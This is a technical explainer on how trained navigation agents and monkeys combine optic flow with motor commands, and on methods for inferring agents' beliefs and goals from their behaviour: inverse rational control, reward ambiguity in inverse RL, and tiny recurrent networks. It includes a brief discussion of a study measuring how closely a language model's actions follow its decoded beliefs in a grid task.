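In both altered tasks, the flow stays accurate while the commands become misleading, so relying on the flow improves performance. An agent that ignored its commands would do at least as well as a filter. With a doubled gain and a target at 300 cm, that agent would stop at 300 cm on average, with a scatter of about 11 cm, whereas the filter with K = 0.8 overshoots by 33 cm. Success in these tasks therefore shows that an agent gives the flow a lot of weight, but it isn't evidence that the agent combines flow and commands as a filter does.

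The size of the overshoot could distinguish the two. Doubling the joystick gain should make a plot of distance travelled against target distance 11% steeper for an agent with K = 0.8 and leave it unchanged for an agent that uses only the flow. Zhang's tutorial provides ample data for this test, with saved runs to 1,000 targets at both gains for each of eight seeds. The tutorial forces its fitted line through the origin, but allowing an intercept would keep the habit of stopping short from affecting the slope.

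A network may still depend on its own commands even if it never receives them as inputs. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues trained a recurrent network of 100 units on a similar steering task, with only the target's position and its own sensed velocity as inputs. It coped with extra sensory noise, but it did less well when the joystick gain changed or when it was pushed, until the researchers retrained its recurrent connections. The network produced the commands itself, so it may have kept a record of them, or it may have learned a way of steering that suited only the old joystick. Either way, a velocity sensor isn't enough for a network to match the modular agent's success.

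After the longer training, Zhang and colleagues also compared the modular agent with an agent that used an EKF in both its actor and its critics. The modular agent did better with strong joysticks and large pushes. This may be because it steered better, or because it gave the flow a weight above 0.8, which is too high for the training task but helps in these two conditions.

According to the notes to their published data, Zhang and colleagues chose a saved version of each agent separately for each task, based on its reward rate in that task. No agent trained on the altered tasks, but performance in those tasks helped determine which version they tested. The version that did well with a doubled joystick gain may therefore not be the version whose weighting they measured with added noise, which makes it harder to connect the weighting with the results.

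### When the flow becomes the worse source

We can also use the filter to predict where the modular agent should fail. The holistic agent outperformed the modular agent when Zhang and colleagues raised the observation noise far above the prediction noise.

The next table shows how large the difference should be. It gives the standard deviation of the estimation error after an agent has driven 300 cm straight ahead at full speed. The observation noise is 180 cm/s, the highest level in the noise tests, and the prediction noise is still 40 cm/s. (The turning noise has risen in proportion.)

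| Weight on the flow | Error in distance | Sideways error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 cm | 90 cm |
| 0.8 | 56 cm | 72 cm |
| 0.5 | 36 cm | 46 cm |
| 0.2 | 19 cm | 24 cm |
| 0.05 (best) | 15 cm | 20 cm |

An EKF with its gain frozen at 0.8 would put the agent inside the reward zone only about 40% of the time, while one with a gain of 0.2 would almost always succeed. The modular agent's failure is therefore what we would expect if it had learned the right weight for its training and couldn't change it. But an agent that used only the flow would fail even more badly, so this test doesn't distinguish that kind of agent from a filter either.

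Macaques seem to handle the loss of flow better. In *Context-invariant beliefs are supported by dynamic reconfiguration of single unit functional connectivity*, three monkeys earned juice on 60% of trials when the ground was dense with triangles and on 55% when it had one-fiftieth as many. Dense and sparse trials came in random order, so any change in the animals' weights had to happen from one trial to the next. According to the study, when the flow was sparse, the monkeys relied more on what they had learned about the joystick.

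The small drop in success doesn't show that the monkeys relied more on their commands when flow was sparse, because nobody knows how much noisier the sparse flow was for them. If it was only slightly noisier, a monkey that gave its commands a fixed weight would also have lost little. Doubling the joystick gain under both sparse and dense flow would settle the question. A monkey that relies more on its commands when flow is sparse should overshoot more on the sparse trials.

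### What relearning would look like

An EKF can adapt to a change in the task if it also estimates the task's properties, such as the joystick gain, instead of keeping them fixed. If the gain doubles, a full push of the joystick produces flow readings of about 400 cm/s instead of 200, with a standard deviation of 89 cm/s. After five readings, or half a second, the filter's estimate of the new gain would have a standard error of about 40 cm/s.

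A filter that estimates the joystick's gain along with the agent's position could also correct its earlier position errors. If the gain is higher than the filter's estimate, the agent has already travelled farther than the filter estimated. The filter's covariance matrix records how the gain and position errors are correlated, so the filter would move its position estimate forward as it raised its gain estimate.

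An agent with a fixed weight of 0.8 would overshoot by 11% at every distance when the gain is doubled, which is 11 cm for a target at 100 cm and 44 cm for one at 400 cm. An agent that relearns the gain should overshoot by a smaller percentage on longer trips, because it has more time to learn. If it remembers the new gain, it should hardly overshoot at all on later trials. Zhang and colleagues' agents can't remember it, because their hidden states reset to zero before every trial. The researchers acknowledge that their agents can't keep learning in a new task as animals can.

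Alefantis and colleagues tested whether 11 people used the first moments of flow to work out how the joystick behaves and then relied on commands alone. They removed the flow after 0.5, 0.75, 1 or 1.5 s of a trip that typically took about 2 s. Accuracy kept improving the longer the flow lasted, so people were still using it well into the trip.

Relearning the noise is harder because the estimator has to infer what has changed from the pattern of gaps between the flow reading and the commanded speed. When the observation noise rises from 20 to 180 cm/s, the typical gap grows from 45 to 184 cm/s, which an estimator could detect within a few steps. If it attributed the increase to noisier flow, it would lower K to 0.05 and reduce its error in distance from 56 to 15 cm. If it attributed the increase to the joystick, it would raise K to 0.99 and do worse than if it had changed nothing.

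| What has changed | Gap between flow and commanded speed | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| The joystick is stronger | Proportional to the command | Predict higher speeds and keep K |
| Something is pushing the agent | Large for about a second, then normal | Follow the flow until the push ends |
| The flow is noisier | Large and random | Lower K |
| The joystick is noisier | Large and random | Raise K |

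As in training, the inputs alone can't separate the last two cases, so the agent would need its reward or a landmark.

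## Inferring an agent's beliefs and goals from its behaviour

Each test so far measures one property of an agent, such as how much weight it gives the flow. If the agent's estimate works like a filter, a researcher can try to explain all its behaviour by its belief at each moment, the assumptions about noise and dynamics behind that belief, and a goal (the rewards and costs that guide its choices). For example, an agent that overshoots when the joystick gain is doubled may be acting sensibly on an outdated assumption about the joystick.

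Inverse rational control infers an agent's assumptions and goal from its behaviour. It assumes the agent does what is best according to its own model of the task, even if that model is wrong. An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, usually infers only the rewards and assumes the agent knows how the world works.

### Working backwards from actions

*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) tests the method on a simulated agent that forages at two boxes. Food appears and disappears in each box at random, and the box's colour is an unreliable hint of whether it contains food. The agent gains 1 for food, and loses 0.3 for pressing a button to open a box and 0.2 for each move. It knows the rules but has some of the numbers wrong. For instance, it assumes food appears in the first box, when it is empty, with probability 0.2 per step, but the true probability is 0.15.

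For any guess at the agent's assumptions and costs, a researcher can calculate its belief about each box and the value Q of every action. Wu and colleagues assume that the agent chooses an action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where a small τ makes mistakes rare. At their setting of τ = 0.2, an agent choosing between pressing and waiting would press 62% of the time if pressing were worth 0.1 more. Multiplying the probabilities of all the agent's actions gives the likelihood of the guess, and the method adjusts the guess to increase this likelihood.

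From 5,000 time steps, the method recovered values close to the agent's own, and the inferred beliefs correlated strongly with the true ones. A new agent built from the estimates chose each action about as often as the original. In a fuller study, *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020), Wu, Pitkow and others also analysed the activity of simulated agents and recovered how that activity represented and updated the agents' beliefs.

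Kwon and colleagues extended the method to the steering task, where positions and joystick settings vary continuously. They also dropped the assumption that the researcher can see the agent's observations, because much of the noise in an animal's senses arises inside the animal. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a family of agents. One pair of networks, an actor and a critic, receives the assumed noise, dynamics and rewards as extra inputs. These change in every training trial, so the networks learn to act well under any of them. An EKF supplies the belief.
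2. Record where the agent under study goes and what it does with the joystick.
3. Guess its assumptions and rewards, then draw 50 sequences of observations that it might have received. Running the EKF on each sequence gives 50 possible histories of its belief.
4. Score the guess by how probable the observations and the agent's actions are under it, averaged over the 50 histories. This averages out the belief, which the researcher never sees.
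5. Change the guess to improve the score, draw new observations and repeat.

Kwon and colleagues tested this on simulated agents with known parameters. With 500 trajectories of about 5 to 15 steps each, the estimates closely matched the true values, though they show this only in a plot and don't report a numerical error. With less data, the likelihood surface was rougher and its peak was farther from the true values.

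The method should be easier to apply to Zhang and colleagues' agents than to macaques. A researcher can record the flow readings that a network receives, so they don't need to draw possible observations, and each guess gives a single history of beliefs. But some assumptions would remain hidden. For example, a filter that assumes noise levels of 40 and 20 cm/s has the same gain of 0.8 as one that assumes 80 and 40 cm/s. A researcher could infer from behaviour which levels the agent assumes only if its uncertainty also affected how it steers.

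### Separating uncertainty from cost

Straub and colleagues developed a method that needs only the agent's movements, not its actions. It models the agent's belief with an EKF and tracks a probability distribution over that belief, given the movements so far. Because it approximates the dynamics as locally linear, it can calculate the likelihood in one pass through the data, without drawing samples.

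The test used four simulated tasks, each with 100 sets of parameters and 50 trajectories per set. The method had to recover the cost of effort, the cost of still moving at the end, the motor noise and the observation noise. The baseline was an adapted version of an earlier method that doesn't model the agent's uncertainty about the state. The table gives the median relative error, where 0.11 means an estimate was off by 11%.

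| Task | EKF-based method | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Navigating to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

A fifth task tested whether the method could separate uncertainty from preference. An agent has to reach a target, but it senses its position more accurately near a light, so it heads for the light first. An observer might mistake this detour for a preference for the light. Straub and colleagues simulated an agent with no such preference, whose observation noise was 0.2 times its horizontal distance from the light. Their method correctly attributed the detour to uncertainty, but the earlier method attributed it to a preference for that side of the room.

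These results, like those of Kwon and colleagues, come from agents that fit the method's assumptions. They therefore show that the method can find the right member of the family of agents it assumes, but not how it would perform on an agent outside that family, and a trained network may well be outside it. Straub and colleagues expect the method to be inaccurate when beliefs have several peaks. They also warn that with many unknown parameters, more than one solution may fit.

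### Two reasons for stopping short

Suppose a target is 300 cm away and an agent stops, on average, at 250 cm. The agent may overestimate how far it has travelled by 20%, so it believes it has reached the target at 250 cm. Or it may estimate its position correctly and stop 50 cm short to save time, much as the modular agents stopped near the edge of the reward zone. The first explanation concerns the agent's belief and the second its goal, but in both cases the agent stops in the same place and earns the same reward.

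Zhang and colleagues attribute their agents' and the monkeys' tendency to stop short of targets to discounting. They measured this shortfall as the slope of a line fitted to stopping distance against target distance, which was below 1. But they forced the line through the origin, so different errors can produce nearly the same slope. Calculating from the published target range, with targets spread evenly over the ground, gives a slope of 0.83 for an agent that overestimates how far it has travelled by 20% and 0.84 for one that always stops 50 cm short.

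Allowing an intercept would help, because a proportional error grows with distance, unlike a fixed margin. The margin that saves the most time should even shrink slightly with distance. For an agent that weights the flow correctly, it falls from about 55 cm for the nearest targets to 45 cm for the farthest, where the agent is less certain of its position and needs more room for error. This calculation ignores sideways errors and braking. The table compares a fixed margin of 50 cm with a 20% overestimate, and adds two measurements that could separate belief from goal more directly.

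| Measurement | Overestimates distance by 20% | Aims 50 cm short |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping point, target at 120 cm | 100 cm | 70 cm |
| Stopping point, target at 400 cm | 333 cm | 350 cm |
| Stopping point, target at 300 cm and still visible (for an animal) | 300 cm | 250 cm |
| Decoded distance to the target on stopping, target at 300 cm (for a network) | 0 cm | 50 cm |

An animal that can still see the target doesn't need to estimate how far it has travelled, so any remaining shortfall probably reflects its goal. Gaze is another clue, because a macaque that is looking at a spot 50 cm ahead when it stops probably hasn't mistaken its own position for the target's. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues found that people steered less accurately when they had to keep their eyes still, which suggests that gaze is closely tied to the estimate. However, the monkeys' gaze followed the target least closely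 at the end of a trial, which is when this test would use it.

The usual decoder won't work for a network. Like the decoders that Zhang and colleagues fitted at each joystick gain, it would correct a constant 20% overestimate and so give a distance of 50 cm under both explanations. The researcher should instead fit a decoder for the distance to the target using only the moments before the agent moves, when the distance follows directly from the target's coordinates and errors in path integration can't affect the decoder. When the agent stops, this decoder should give 0 cm if the agent has misjudged its travel and 50 cm if it has stopped short to save time. This assumes that the network encodes distance the same way throughout the trial. If the decoded distance didn't fall as the agent approached the target, the test would be invalid.

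### Different beliefs and goals, same behaviour

Even if a researcher knew exactly what an agent believed, its behaviour wouldn't reveal its full reward function. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a basic problem for economists and machine-learning researchers alike. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a whole family of rewards that produce the same behaviour:

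r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ·E[Φ(s′)]

Here Φ can be any function of the state, γ is the discount factor and E is the average over possible next states. Each state adds Φ(s) to the agent's reward, but the same amount was subtracted, on average, one step earlier. Over the long run, these terms cancel except for Φ of the starting state, which no action can change. Adding a bonus for being near the target and an equal penalty for getting there would therefore not change how the agent steers.

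Inverse rational control avoids much of this ambiguity by allowing only a few kinds of reward and cost, but errors in the estimated beliefs and costs can still offset each other. Wu and colleagues overestimated both the agent's optimism about food and its cost for pressing the button, and these two errors seem to have offset each other.

A small calculation shows how close the balance can be. Agent A assumes, like Wu and colleagues' agent for the first box, that food appears with probability 0.2 per step and disappears with probability 0.1. Each press reduces its reward by 0.3. A hypothetical agent B assumes probabilities of 0.25 and 0.08, and each press reduces its reward by 0.4. The table gives the probability each agent assigns to food being in a box it has emptied, ignoring the colour hints, and its immediate expected gain from pressing.

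| Steps since emptying the box | A's belief | A's gain | B's belief | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

The agents have different beliefs about the food but expect nearly the same gain from pressing. Much more data might distinguish them, as might changing the task so that their different costs no longer offset their different beliefs. For example, doubling the value of food would raise B's gain after five steps by 0.66 and A's by 0.55.

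Researchers can also check inferred beliefs against activity inside the agent. Baylor College of Medicine's *AI helps scientists understand brain activity behind thoughts* explains how Pitkow and his colleagues compare changes in the inferred beliefs with changes in the brain's representation of them. If the two change together, the researchers can be more confident in the inferred beliefs. In a seminar abstract, Pitkow describes applying this to an artificial network trained on a foraging task, where the team inferred beliefs from the network's behaviour and then found the activity that represented them.

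This check can rule out an explanation in which beliefs rise and fall at the wrong times. It would do little to distinguish agent A from agent B, because their belief curves have almost the same shape and a linear decoder can correct for the difference in height. Like the decoder for stopping distance, it would need calibrating on moments when the researcher already knows what the agent believes.

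With a trained agent, the researcher also knows the reward function used in training. Fixing the goal to match it would leave only the agent's assumptions to infer. But an imperfectly trained agent may act as if it had a different goal. For instance, the "holistic EKF" agent took inefficient paths because of its critic, not its estimate. Inverse rational control would have to attribute those paths, wrongly, to mistaken assumptions or unusual costs.

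### When actions don't follow beliefs

Inverse rational control allows for random mistakes but assumes that an agent generally acts on its beliefs. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the language model gpt-oss-20b does so. The model moves through a 9-by-9 grid, where it must collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It sees the whole grid as text at every step, so the task is fully observable.

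Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's belief about its location, the key and the door from its internal activity. They inferred how much it valued each state from its choices, then calculated

gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the action taken

with both averages taken over the decoded belief. The gap is zero if the model always does what its belief and values recommend. Across 3,194 decisions, it averaged 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to act immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first.

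After reasoning, the model's actions were more consistent with its decoded beliefs, but those beliefs were less precise. On states that the decoder hadn't seen in training, it identified the exact location 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% afterwards. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues describe, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it anyway.

The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the inferred values predicted behaviour poorly. They predicted 29% of the model's actions before reasoning and 45% after it, while guessing among four directions would get 25% right. Some of the gap may therefore come from errors in the inferred values. Okcu and colleagues fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so some of the fall in the gap may reflect a better fit to the later choices. They also caution that their decoders and inferred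 values may differ from what the model uses.

Their results also show that decoding something from a model's activity isn't enough to establish that this activity controls what the model does. The researchers could decode how decided the model was, but pushing its activity towards a particular action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as pushing in a random direction. Researchers studying a steering agent should therefore test whether shifting its decoded position changes how it steers before they try to infer its goal.

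### Fitting a small network instead

Another approach makes no assumption about beliefs or rationality. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained networks to predict the choices of individual animals and people in six reward-learning tasks. The networks often had only one to four units, few enough to plot a network's full behaviour.

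In the animal tasks, these networks predicted choices better than over 30 existing models, including ideal Bayesian observers with full knowledge of the task. Two units were enough to model monkeys choosing between two options whose payoffs occasionally swapped, and four were enough for mice in a more complicated task. In human tasks, networks with 5 to 20 units did best.

Small networks need more data than simpler models, because even those with one or two units have 40 to 80 adjustable parameters. They needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to outperform the existing models. Ji-An and colleagues trained a large network on all the subjects, then trained a small one to imitate its predictions for a single subject. In one task, this cut the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350. Data would not be an obstacle for simulated agents, which can run any number of trials.

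The number of units a network needs indicates how many quantities a subject carries from one step to the next. When Ji-An and colleagues fitted the networks to simulated agents, the best network had as many units as the agent had changing variables. The number of units could also distinguish between types of filter, because a constant-gain filter has to store only its estimate, whereas a Kalman filter whose gain keeps changing must also store the estimate's uncertainty.

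In the ordinary steering task, the EKF's estimate requires only two remembered numbers, the distance and direction to the target, because the filter estimates its velocities from scratch at each step. If a third unit in the small network improved predictions of an agent's steering, the agent might also be tracking its uncertainty or the elapsed time, or the unit might just be helping the network calculate the effects of turning. Ji-An and colleagues studied choices between a few options, so it is unknown how well the approach would work for continuous steering.

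A researcher can also plot how a network's internal variable changes after each observation. For a filter with constant gain K that estimates m and observes z, the change is K(z − m). For a given z, plotting this change against m gives a straight line with slope −K. If the gain changed with uncertainty, the same m and z could produce different changes, and the points would no longer fall on one line. Ji-An and colleagues used such plots to find learning rates that varied in ways the standard models had missed.

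A small network can reveal a strategy that nobody thought to include in a family of rational agents. If it predicts new trials much better than the best-fitting filter in that family, the family fails to capture something systematic in the behaviour. However, the network predicts actions without separating belief from goal. If the data came from targets at a single distance, an agent that overestimates its distance and one that stops early to save time could both be fitted by the same small network.

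The two approaches also differ in what they can predict. A filter fitted to data from the normal joystick can predict the overshoot when the joystick gain doubles. A small network fitted to the same data could be badly wrong, because its training never required it to distinguish a command from the speed it normally produces. Rawat and Rust make a similar distinction in economics. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, so its past sales reveal little about what would happen under a much lower tax. To predict the effect, economists first inferred what buyers want and then calculated what they would do under the new tax.

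*Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) combines the approaches by building neural networks into a simple learning model. For the steering agents, a hybrid could keep the filter's equations for adding up movements but use a small network to set the gain at each step. If the network set the gain to 0.8 at every step, a fixed weight would be enough to explain the agent's estimate. If the gain varied, its pattern would show what the agent was responding to.
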